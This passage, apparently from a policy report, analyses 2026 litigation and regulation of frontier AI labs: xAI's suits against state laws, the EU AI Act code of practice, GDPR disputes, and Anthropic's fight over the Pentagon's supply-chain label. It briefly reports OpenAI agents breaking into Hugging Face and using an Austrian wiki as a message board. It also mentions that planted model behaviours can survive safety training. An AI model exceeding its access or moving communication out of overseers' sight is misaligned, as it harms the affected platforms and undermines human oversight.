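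xAI faced a harder test in Minnesota, which is in the Eighth Circuit, than in California. In the Eighth Circuit, a party that wants to block a statute must show that it is likely to win, whereas a fair chance can be enough in other cases. It must also prove irreparable harm separately, even when it claims a violation of free speech. In February 2026, the Eighth Circuit had refused to block Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes because the challenger had waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

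A delay of under three months is much shorter, but the state drew a persuasive comparison with its ban on prediction markets. That ban was also due to take effect on 1 August, and three sets of challengers sued between 19 May and 3 June, early enough for a court to rule in July. The state's other argument, that xAI stood to lose only money, is less convincing. States are generally immune from damages claims in federal court, so xAI could probably never have recovered its losses.

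xAI's own compliance also weakened its case. It had told the court that it disabled undressing for users in Minnesota and added location-specific restrictions, and it reported that moderation of image-editing prompts from the state rose by more than 10%. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*, notes that these changes became part of the court's assessment of whether xAI needed urgent help. A company that adapts in time avoids the penalties, and then finds it harder to show that they threaten it.

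Frank also refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026), but the Eighth Circuit granted xAI an injunction on 2 October (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). Appeals judges normally weigh the same four factors when they grant such an order, so they presumably thought the delay less damaging than Frank did. Their view of the free speech claim is unknown. News reports describe the ban as on hold, but after *Trump v. CASA* other companies would be unwise to rely on xAI's injunction.

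### Suing early as a strategy

In early December 2026, xAI had not won a ruling that any of the three laws is unconstitutional, yet only California's still bound it. It had mostly won delay, which is valuable to a company whose products change every few months.

The strategy also limits what xAI risks if it loses. A company that ignores a law and then defends itself by arguing that the law is invalid faces penalties if it is wrong. xAI did not have to take that risk. It posted a limited summary in California, changed Grok in Minnesota while the ban was in force, and had nothing to obey in Colorado because the old law never took effect. In the terms of the economic model, it took modest care while trying to lower the standard. It had little alternative in Minnesota, where penalties for a few thousand images could reach billions of dollars.

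A firm can save compliance costs by waiting to comply, but if it also delays its lawsuit, it may fail to get an injunction. In California and Minnesota, xAI sued within five days of each law's effective date, though it had known about California's AB 2013 for fifteen months.

xAI had little choice of court. Colorado and Minnesota each have a single federal trial district, and a suit against a state official generally belongs in that official's state. California has four districts, but all their appeals go to the Ninth Circuit. Spreading the suits over three states did give the company access to three different appeals courts, and so a better chance of a circuit split on how the First Amendment applies to AI developers.

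These lawsuits also harm the public. Rashkovich warns that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably" while models become more capable. After Colorado, other legislatures also have reason to expect a federal lawsuit if they pass a similar law. But a state that writes a law too broadly should have to defend it, and Bernal's order shows that a court can leave a disclosure rule in effect while it examines the objections.

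### Why the other labs did not sue

None of the other four frontier labs is known to have challenged any of these three laws in its own name. A constitutional challenge costs millions of dollars, which is little to a company that spends billions on computing, so expense cannot be the main reason. The decision depends on how the cost compares with the gain. A short training-data summary costs less than a lawsuit, and a lab that already blocks sexual images of real people gains little from defeating Minnesota's ban.

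Reputation explains more in Minnesota, where a plaintiff would have had to oppose an almost unanimous law against fake nude images, many of them of children. SpaceX, xAI's parent, had already set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible litigation losses, including claims over Grok's images, so xAI had less reputation to protect on this subject than its rivals did. But large companies are generally willing to sue states. Meta, TikTok and Google each sued California over another law, and a federal judge denied them preliminary injunctions in August 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

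Free-riding is a plausible reason other labs did not sue in California. Suppose, with invented figures, that a challenge costs $4 million, has a 20% chance of success and would be worth $10 million to each of five labs. A single lab's expected benefit is $2 million, less than the cost, so it stays out, although the five together would expect $10 million. If one lab sues anyway, the others can wait for the result. A Ninth Circuit win on compelled speech would help them all, but a loss would bind them too, so a lab that doubted xAI's arguments would have preferred that nobody test them.

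Free-riding does not explain why xAI was the lab that sued. On the figures above, suing made sense only if winning was worth more than $20 million to xAI or if it cared about something besides money. Experience may be one reason, since another lawsuit costs less and looks more promising to a group of companies that has sued before. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Musk's social network was denied an injunction in the trial court but won on appeal, with support from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). Its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* defends a trial-court victory over California in another appeal.

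The other explanation is conviction. The Colorado complaint presents Grok as a model free of "political correctness", and a law against biased outcomes conflicts with that selling point far more than with anything Anthropic or Google advertises. xAI has fought rules about its data and its model's output but accepted rules about catastrophic risk. In 2024 Musk publicly supported SB 1047, a California safety bill stricter than SB 53. xAI published a framework under SB 53 and signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, though it declined the rest of the code.

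## The EU's AI code of practice and shifting European deadlines

Most frontier labs signed all three chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, while xAI signed one and Meta signed none. The code is voluntary, but it explains binding duties under the AI Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, and European authorities have disagreed about how privacy law applies to AI training.

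### The duties and their dates

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

A model poses a systemic risk if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes a model is this capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

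These duties took effect in stages:

- 2 August 2025: the duties began for newly released models.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained the power to enforce them.
- 2 August 2027: models that were already on sale before August 2025 must comply.

The duties therefore applied to the labs for a year before the Commission could punish a breach. It can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A lab with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

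Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer to an information request. Before ordering any measure, the Commission normally opens a dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, which it can then make binding. A lab will therefore usually have a chance to negotiate before it loses access to the European market.

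### What the code contains

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the code, with more than 1,400 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters:

- Transparency: a signatory fills in a standard form for each model, covering its design, training data and energy use, and keeps the form for ten years.
- Copyright: a signatory collects only web content that it can lawfully access, obeys machine-readable opt-outs, avoids known pirate sites, limits infringing output and handles complaints from rightsholders.
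- Safety and security: a signatory whose model poses a systemic risk writes a safety framework and reports to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is much more specific than SB 53. A lab must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not reached, and estimate when they will reach it. It may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. By the release date, it must give the AI Office an unredacted report on the model. For its most capable models, it must normally update that report every six months.

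Incident reports are due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health. The five-day deadline covers the theft of a model's weights, which California's narrower definition of an incident mostly leaves out.

Signatories mainly gain predictability, because the Commission concentrates on checking whether they follow the code. Until August 2026, the Commission also treated signatories that had not yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. In return, signatories accept fixed deadlines and show the regulator material they might prefer to keep private. Even then, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

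A company that declines to sign the code has to prove compliance in another way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it should explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the code, and it may face more requests for information and access. The code is therefore likely to influence what the AI Office expects even from companies that rejected it. In the economic model, signing narrows the range of standards a firm might face. It commits the firm to very little, because a signatory can withdraw at any time.

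### What the labs said and did

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created "legal uncertainties" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The European Commission maintains that the code creates no new obligations and only helps companies meet existing ones.

Each side is partly right. A lab that reported a disruption of critical infrastructure after three days would miss the code's deadline, but might still have reported "without undue delay", as the Act requires. The code is therefore stricter than the Act's wording in places, though it is voluntary. Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because Meta must still comply with the Act's vaguer wording and now has less guidance on how to do so.

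Meta had other possible reasons to refuse. It released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download, and a company has trouble monitoring a model that runs on other people's computers. American authors were also suing Meta over books from pirate sites, and the code's copyright chapter tells signatories to avoid such sites. But copyright alone cannot explain a complete refusal, because the Commission had already said that companies could opt out of individual chapters (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice for general-purpose AI*, 2025).

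xAI used that option. It supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", in a statement that appears in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). This is only partly true, since the EU's 2019 copyright directive already protects opt-outs and requires lawful access for data mining. The commitments on infringing output and complaints do add detail to Article 53, which requires only a policy. By refusing the other two chapters, xAI kept the duties behind them and lost the simplest way to show that it meets them. Its lawsuit five months later against California's training-data law was consistent with this choice.

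Google signed all three chapters of the code but warned that the Act and the code "risk slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI". It objected to slower approvals and to revealing trade secrets. The code does not require the Commission to approve a model before release, and a lab that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver its full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report. The office must keep the unredacted reports confidential, but Google's concern about trade secrets is still more reasonable than its concern about delay, because the reports also describe how a lab plans to develop the model over the next six months.

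Anthropic said the code advanced "the principles of transparency, safety, and accountability", according to Silicon Canals. The safety chapter resembles the framework Anthropic already had. The copyright chapter would have been harder to accept in 2021, when Anthropic was still using pirate sites. OpenAI described signing as a practical way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe. In July 2026, days before enforcement began, the company set out how its safety work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

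None of the five had changed its position by September 2026. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* then listed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as full signatories and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter, but did not list Meta. In July 2026, Meta agreed to sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presents this as a continuation of the labelling Meta announced in February 2024. PPC Land (2026) sees no contradiction between Meta's positions on the two codes, because the labelling code concerns what models produce rather than how companies build them. Labs seem more willing to sign commitments close to their existing practice.

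### How the Commission has used its powers

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 providers, mostly companies not yet in informal contact with the office. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Commission has not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

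Events soon tested the new powers. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. If the incident counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had to file an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved, but neither the filing date nor the classification is public.

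On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

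The Commission is not publicly known to have fined a model provider or restricted a model under the Act, and it has limited staff for the work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 people in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. An open letter to EU leaders in November warned that the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations and called for the capacity to check those declarations.

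American pressure also makes enforcement harder to predict. When the European Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. A lab might hope that such threats will discourage the Commission, but the political situation could change before an investigation ends.

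### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education, mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Parliament approved the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

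| Rule | Previous date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking by AI systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on systems that create non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Commission enforcement against general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

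The delay rewarded companies that had put off preparing for the high-risk rules. If a compliance system costs €10 million and a company discounts future spending at 15% a year, paying for it 16 months later saves about €1.7 million in present value. Waiting also avoids building to a standard that may still change. A company that prepared on time got little in return beyond experience, although much of its work on testing and record-keeping will still be useful.

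Waiting was still risky because the old deadline remained law until the amendments took effect, and a dispute over any part of the package could have delayed all of it. The risk fell sharply only after the two votes in June.

Frontier labs gained much less because the dates for the duties on their models did not change. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had pointed out that the proposal did not change the enforcement of those duties. A lab that stopped preparing after hearing that Europe was delaying the AI Act could therefore have been in breach on 2 August. Labs still benefit indirectly, since some sell high-risk systems and many of their customers build them.

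The package also put the AI Office in charge of supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so ChatGPT falls mostly under one authority rather than 27 national ones. The new ban on sexual content covers much the same conduct as the Minnesota law that xAI is fighting, and an American injunction does not protect xAI in Europe.

### Meta's use of Europeans' posts

European authorities have had a longer dispute over privacy law than over the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to use personal data only if it has a legal basis, such as a person's consent. A company can also rely on its "legitimate interests" if the use is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh those interests. The regulator in the country where a company has its EU headquarters takes the lead, which for Meta is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

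In spring 2024 Meta told Europeans that from 26 June it would train its AI models on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. It cited legitimate interests as its legal basis and offered users a form to object. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints in eleven countries, arguing that Meta needed consent. On 14 June, after discussions with the Irish regulator, Meta paused the plan, calling the pause a step backwards for European innovation.

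The Irish regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, for a common position. In December 2024 the board said that legitimate interests could justify AI training, depending on the circumstances. This answer made Meta's plan possible without approving it. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training on 27 May, and the authorities then reacted in different ways:

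1. The Irish regulator reviewed the plan and said on 21 May that Meta had improved its notices, made objecting easier and strengthened its measures for removing identifying details. It did not try to stop the training, but told Meta to report later on how well the safeguards worked.
2. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, doubted that the plan was lawful. He opened an urgent procedure, which allows a regulator other than the lead one to impose a temporary ban in its own territory for up to three months.
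3. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected a consumer organisation's request for an injunction on 23 May. After a summary review, it found that Meta's interest in training outweighed the users' interests, partly because the posts were already public and users could object.

Fuchs dropped his procedure on 27 May, citing the court's decision and the need for a consistent European approach. Meta began training that day.

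Meta followed the Irish regulator, which had the strongest claim to authority over it. It paused when the regulator objected and went ahead when the objections ended, despite the dispute in Germany. The pause delayed its training on European posts by eleven months. Meta could have started in 2024 and defended itself later, as it did with books, but under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover and order it to stop. Regulators were also already watching Meta, and the GDPR forced it to notify users in advance, whereas it had taken the books without telling their authors.

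Meta's win in Cologne did not fully settle the dispute, because the court decided on a summary review and a court hearing the full case could disagree. The summary proceedings do not allow an appeal to Germany's highest civil court. But delay helps Meta, because removing one person's posts from a trained model is very difficult. In August 2025 another German court, in Schleswig, refused a Dutch foundation's request to stop the training because the foundation had delayed and the matter was no longer urgent. A similar delay had hurt xAI in Minnesota.

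Musk's social network X had taken the opposite approach in 2024, when it began using Europeans' posts to train Grok without first giving them a clear way to object. The Irish regulator went to court that August, and X agreed within days to suspend its use of the posts, then made the commitment permanent. Meta's more cautious approach achieved more, since Meta was in practice allowed to train.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

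OpenAI faced regulators in several countries because it had no EU headquarters when ChatGPT became popular. Italy's data protection authority acted first. On 30 March 2023 it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data for training.

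In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data before identifying a proper legal basis, had failed to notify the authority of a data breach and lacked adequate age checks. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the relevant period. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

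Italy's order was more effective than its fine. OpenAI changed its service within a month of the order because it had lost access to a market. The fine had no lasting financial effect because a court annulled it, but the safeguards remained.

In February 2024, OpenAI made its Dublin office responsible for European users' data. The Irish regulator then became its lead authority, and the Italian regulator sent it the file for any continuing violations. It looks as if OpenAI was choosing its regulator, and the change gave it one main privacy regulator instead of many. But companies also open offices in Dublin for its tax rules and English-speaking staff, and the GDPR encourages them to have a main establishment in the EU.

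### Products that reached Europe late

Labs have often launched products in the EU months after their first release. The evidence that the law caused the delay varies considerably:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Evidence that law caused the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Strong: the Irish regulator said Google had not given it enough information |
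| Claude's website | July 2023 | May 2024 | Weak: Anthropic did not publicly blame a law |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Strong for the period after June 2024 |
| Google's AI Overviews in search | May 2024 | March 2025 | Moderate: Google had reached more than 100 countries by October 2024, but not the EU |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode | September 2024 | October 2024 | Weak: OpenAI gave no detailed explanation |
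| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Weak: Britain, which is outside the EU, also waited |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models cannot have caused any of these delays directly, because they began only in August 2025. Where the cause is known, privacy law is the better explanation, but it only partly explains even Meta AI's delay. Meta said in June 2024 that without European data it could offer only a "second-rate experience", but in March 2025 it launched a text version that had not been trained on its European users' data. Meta could probably have launched that version earlier, and its explanation was also useful in its campaign against European regulation.

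Meta went further with its downloadable models. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still excluded companies based in the EU. This fits the economic case for delaying steps that cannot be undone.

American as well as European rules can threaten the availability of AI models in Europe. Cornelißen notes that American restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly a model can become unavailable.

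### Whether the rules changed conduct outside Europe

The code has influenced the documents that labs produce for the whole world. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, draws primarily on the code's safety chapter and secondarily on SB 53. As the theory of the Brussels effect predicts, a lab has little reason to write separate frameworks for different places. OpenAI had asked California to accept the EU code in place of state rules.

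The code's separate effect on safety practice is harder to identify. All five labs except xAI had published full frameworks before July 2025, and SB 53 became law only two months after the code appeared. More thorough testing for the AI Office also makes a model safer for Americans, but no lab is publicly known to have delayed or altered a model worldwide because of the EU's rules. The 2026 incidents may provide the first real evidence if OpenAI or Anthropic changes its safeguards worldwide in response to the Commission's questions.

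The labs did not extend Europe's privacy protections to users elsewhere. Meta gave Europeans a right to object to training on their posts but did not offer this to Americans, although it could have put the same form on every account. Google and Meta also held products back from the EU while selling them unchanged elsewhere. The companies could easily treat Europe separately because they know where their users are.

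## Anthropic's two lawsuits over the Pentagon's supply-chain label

Anthropic lifted many of its usual limits on Claude for the US military but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic drop both. When the company refused in February 2026, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the labels in two courts, winning in San Francisco and losing in Washington.

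### The two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that their terms allowed them to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million over two years. The two restrictions applied throughout.

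Anthropic's limits on how the military could use its models were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained those two in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

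The department held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Michael later told the court that in December Anthropic had wanted the military to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander could reasonably object to doing that during an operation. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei had assured the department that the company had no objection to it.

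### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national defence. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

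The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and the department notified Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The department's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which would have ended in early September.

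### Why two statutes led to two courts

The older statute, Section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010 and covers the information systems the military uses for national security. It has no special route for appeals, so Anthropic could sue in an ordinary trial court and chose the one in its home city. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 requires companies to file challenges directly in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

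The two laws also define supply-chain risk differently. Section 3252 defines it as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" the system. The 2018 law refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, ends its list of acts with "otherwise manipulate", and covers information technology in general.

| | San Francisco trial court (Judge Rita Lin) | D.C. Circuit (Judges Katsas, Rao and Henderson) |
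|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, the 2018 law |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the label and both bans | 8 April: refused to pause the label |
| Final ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | The government retaliated | The dispute was about a contract term |
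| Due process | The government violated it | The government satisfied it |
| Evidence of risk | "Slim" | "Ample" |

### Lin's reasoning

Lin's March injunction restored the situation as it stood before 27 February but left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. In August she made the result final.

On its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions. Lin relied on the government's own four-page memo behind the label, in which Michael complained that Anthropic "opted to publicly spat" with the department and was increasingly hostile in the press. The file contained no supply-chain concern about the company from before the dispute became public.

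The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin rejected this partly because government lawyers had said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. She concluded that accepting the department's terms would not have protected the company from the label. That conclusion is questionable, because Hegseth had offered Anthropic that bargain on 24 February. The memo's wording and the timing are better evidence of retaliation.

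Lin also found that the government should have told Anthropic its reasons, and let the company answer them, before imposing the label. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about the Chinese company Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. A hearing might have changed the outcome for Anthropic, since Michael's main fear was that the company could disable Claude during a battle. Anthropic showed that it could not, and the government dropped the claim.

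The government then argued that Anthropic could hide a flaw in a future model. The concern is serious in principle, because researchers, including Anthropic's own, have shown that a deliberately planted behaviour can survive safety training. But it applies to any AI supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than comparable models. The only remaining ground for singling out Anthropic was the department's distrust of the company. Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary.

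She also found procedural errors. The department had not recorded which milder measures it considered, and Michael had written the risk assessment himself although the rules gave that task to the under secretary for intelligence. The government no longer defended Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic and admitted that no statute authorised it. Anthropic lost only some claims against particular agencies and its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's powers.

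Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. case, gave the main argument against the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (America First Policy Institute, 2026). He argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses, but he agreed with her that invoking national security cannot end judicial review.

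### The D.C. Circuit's reasoning

In its April order, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The court did agree to hear the case quickly. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the argument on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are, while Judge Karen Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach.

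Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. The central question was whether "manipulate" in the 2018 law implies bad intent. Katsas took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, a supplier that controls what its product will do can be a risk whatever its motives. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the test as "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic.

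The majority then found enough evidence of risk. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. Katsas rejected the free speech claim because the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

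Henderson's dissent dealt only with the meaning of the statute. She concluded from its other verbs and its history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception. Judges often read a general word at the end of a list as similar to the words before it, and in this list "sabotage" and "maliciously" come first. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise contrasts the majority's dictionary definitions with Congress's account of the threats it had in mind.

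An advantage of Katsas's reading is that a weapon system that stops working does the same damage whether its maker is a spy or objects to its use on moral grounds. Its weakness is that it covers too much. Many software companies enforce licence terms, such as limits on the number of users. Under the majority's definitions, such a company could be a supply-chain risk if the department found its limit unreasonable.

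### How far the rulings conflict

Both courts could be right about the statutes. One law requires an adversary and the other does not, so the same supplier could fall under only the second. Lin's case also included the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, whereas the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law. Measures that reached agencies with no military role are easier to see as punishment than a decision about the military's own software.

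The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Both labels date from 3 March, and Michael's memo was the main justification for each. Lin read it as evidence that the department was punishing speech, while Katsas saw a disagreement over contract terms. They also disagreed about whether Anthropic was entitled to respond before the department acted. They weighed the same evidence differently, partly because Katsas thought judges should defer more to the military on security questions.

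The government can obey both rulings at once, because Lin's order lets civilian agencies use Claude while the D.C. Circuit's order lets the Pentagon exclude it. A contractor with both military and civilian customers has to follow the stricter ruling for its defence work.

### What agencies, contractors and Anthropic did

Civilian agencies had quickly begun cutting ties with Anthropic in February and March. The Treasury announced that it was ending all use of Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders. After the March injunction, the government's conduct became inconsistent. In April, Anthropic offered selected users Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities. According to news reports cited by Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying it. Government lawyers defended the label in May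 while officials worked out how to adopt Mythos, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the label the D.C. Circuit left standing bars contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Hegseth's original order would also have covered their private business, and many contractors reacted to that broader threat. Before the injunction, many were looking for ways to end their reliance on Claude. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to defence, and more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the label meant for them. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether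 to stop using the company's products altogether.

Nobody outside Anthropic has measured the effect on its revenue. The company estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring and its valuation had risen. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was by then protecting the company. Anthropic could also have grown quickly and still lost sales. Some customers came to Anthropic because of the dispute, and Claude reached the top of Apple's US ranking of free apps the weekend after the ban.

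Anthropic is not publicly known to have dropped either restriction. It made its concessions before the deadline and was still exchanging contract drafts with Michael on 4 March.

### What rival labs accepted

OpenAI had received an agreement of the same kind and maximum value as Anthropic's in June 2025, and Google and xAI in July, so Hegseth's January order applied to them too. They responded in different ways:

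- xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline.
- OpenAI announced a deal for classified work on the night of 27 February. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but said that the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. It also kept control of its own safety layer. After criticism, it added explicit wording on the surveillance of Americans.
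- Google reportedly agreed to "any lawful government purpose" in April. Its contract is said to state that the system is not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but to give Google no veto over lawful decisions.

Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies in 2024. Because customers run Llama on their own computers, Meta would have had trouble enforcing any limit on its use.

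In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". OpenAI could answer that a deal with some protections does more good than leaving the work to a supplier with none. The limits that OpenAI and Google described resemble Anthropic's, and the larger difference is who decides what they mean. Limits that refer to existing law and policy change when the law or policy does, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted terms that could not change without its consent.

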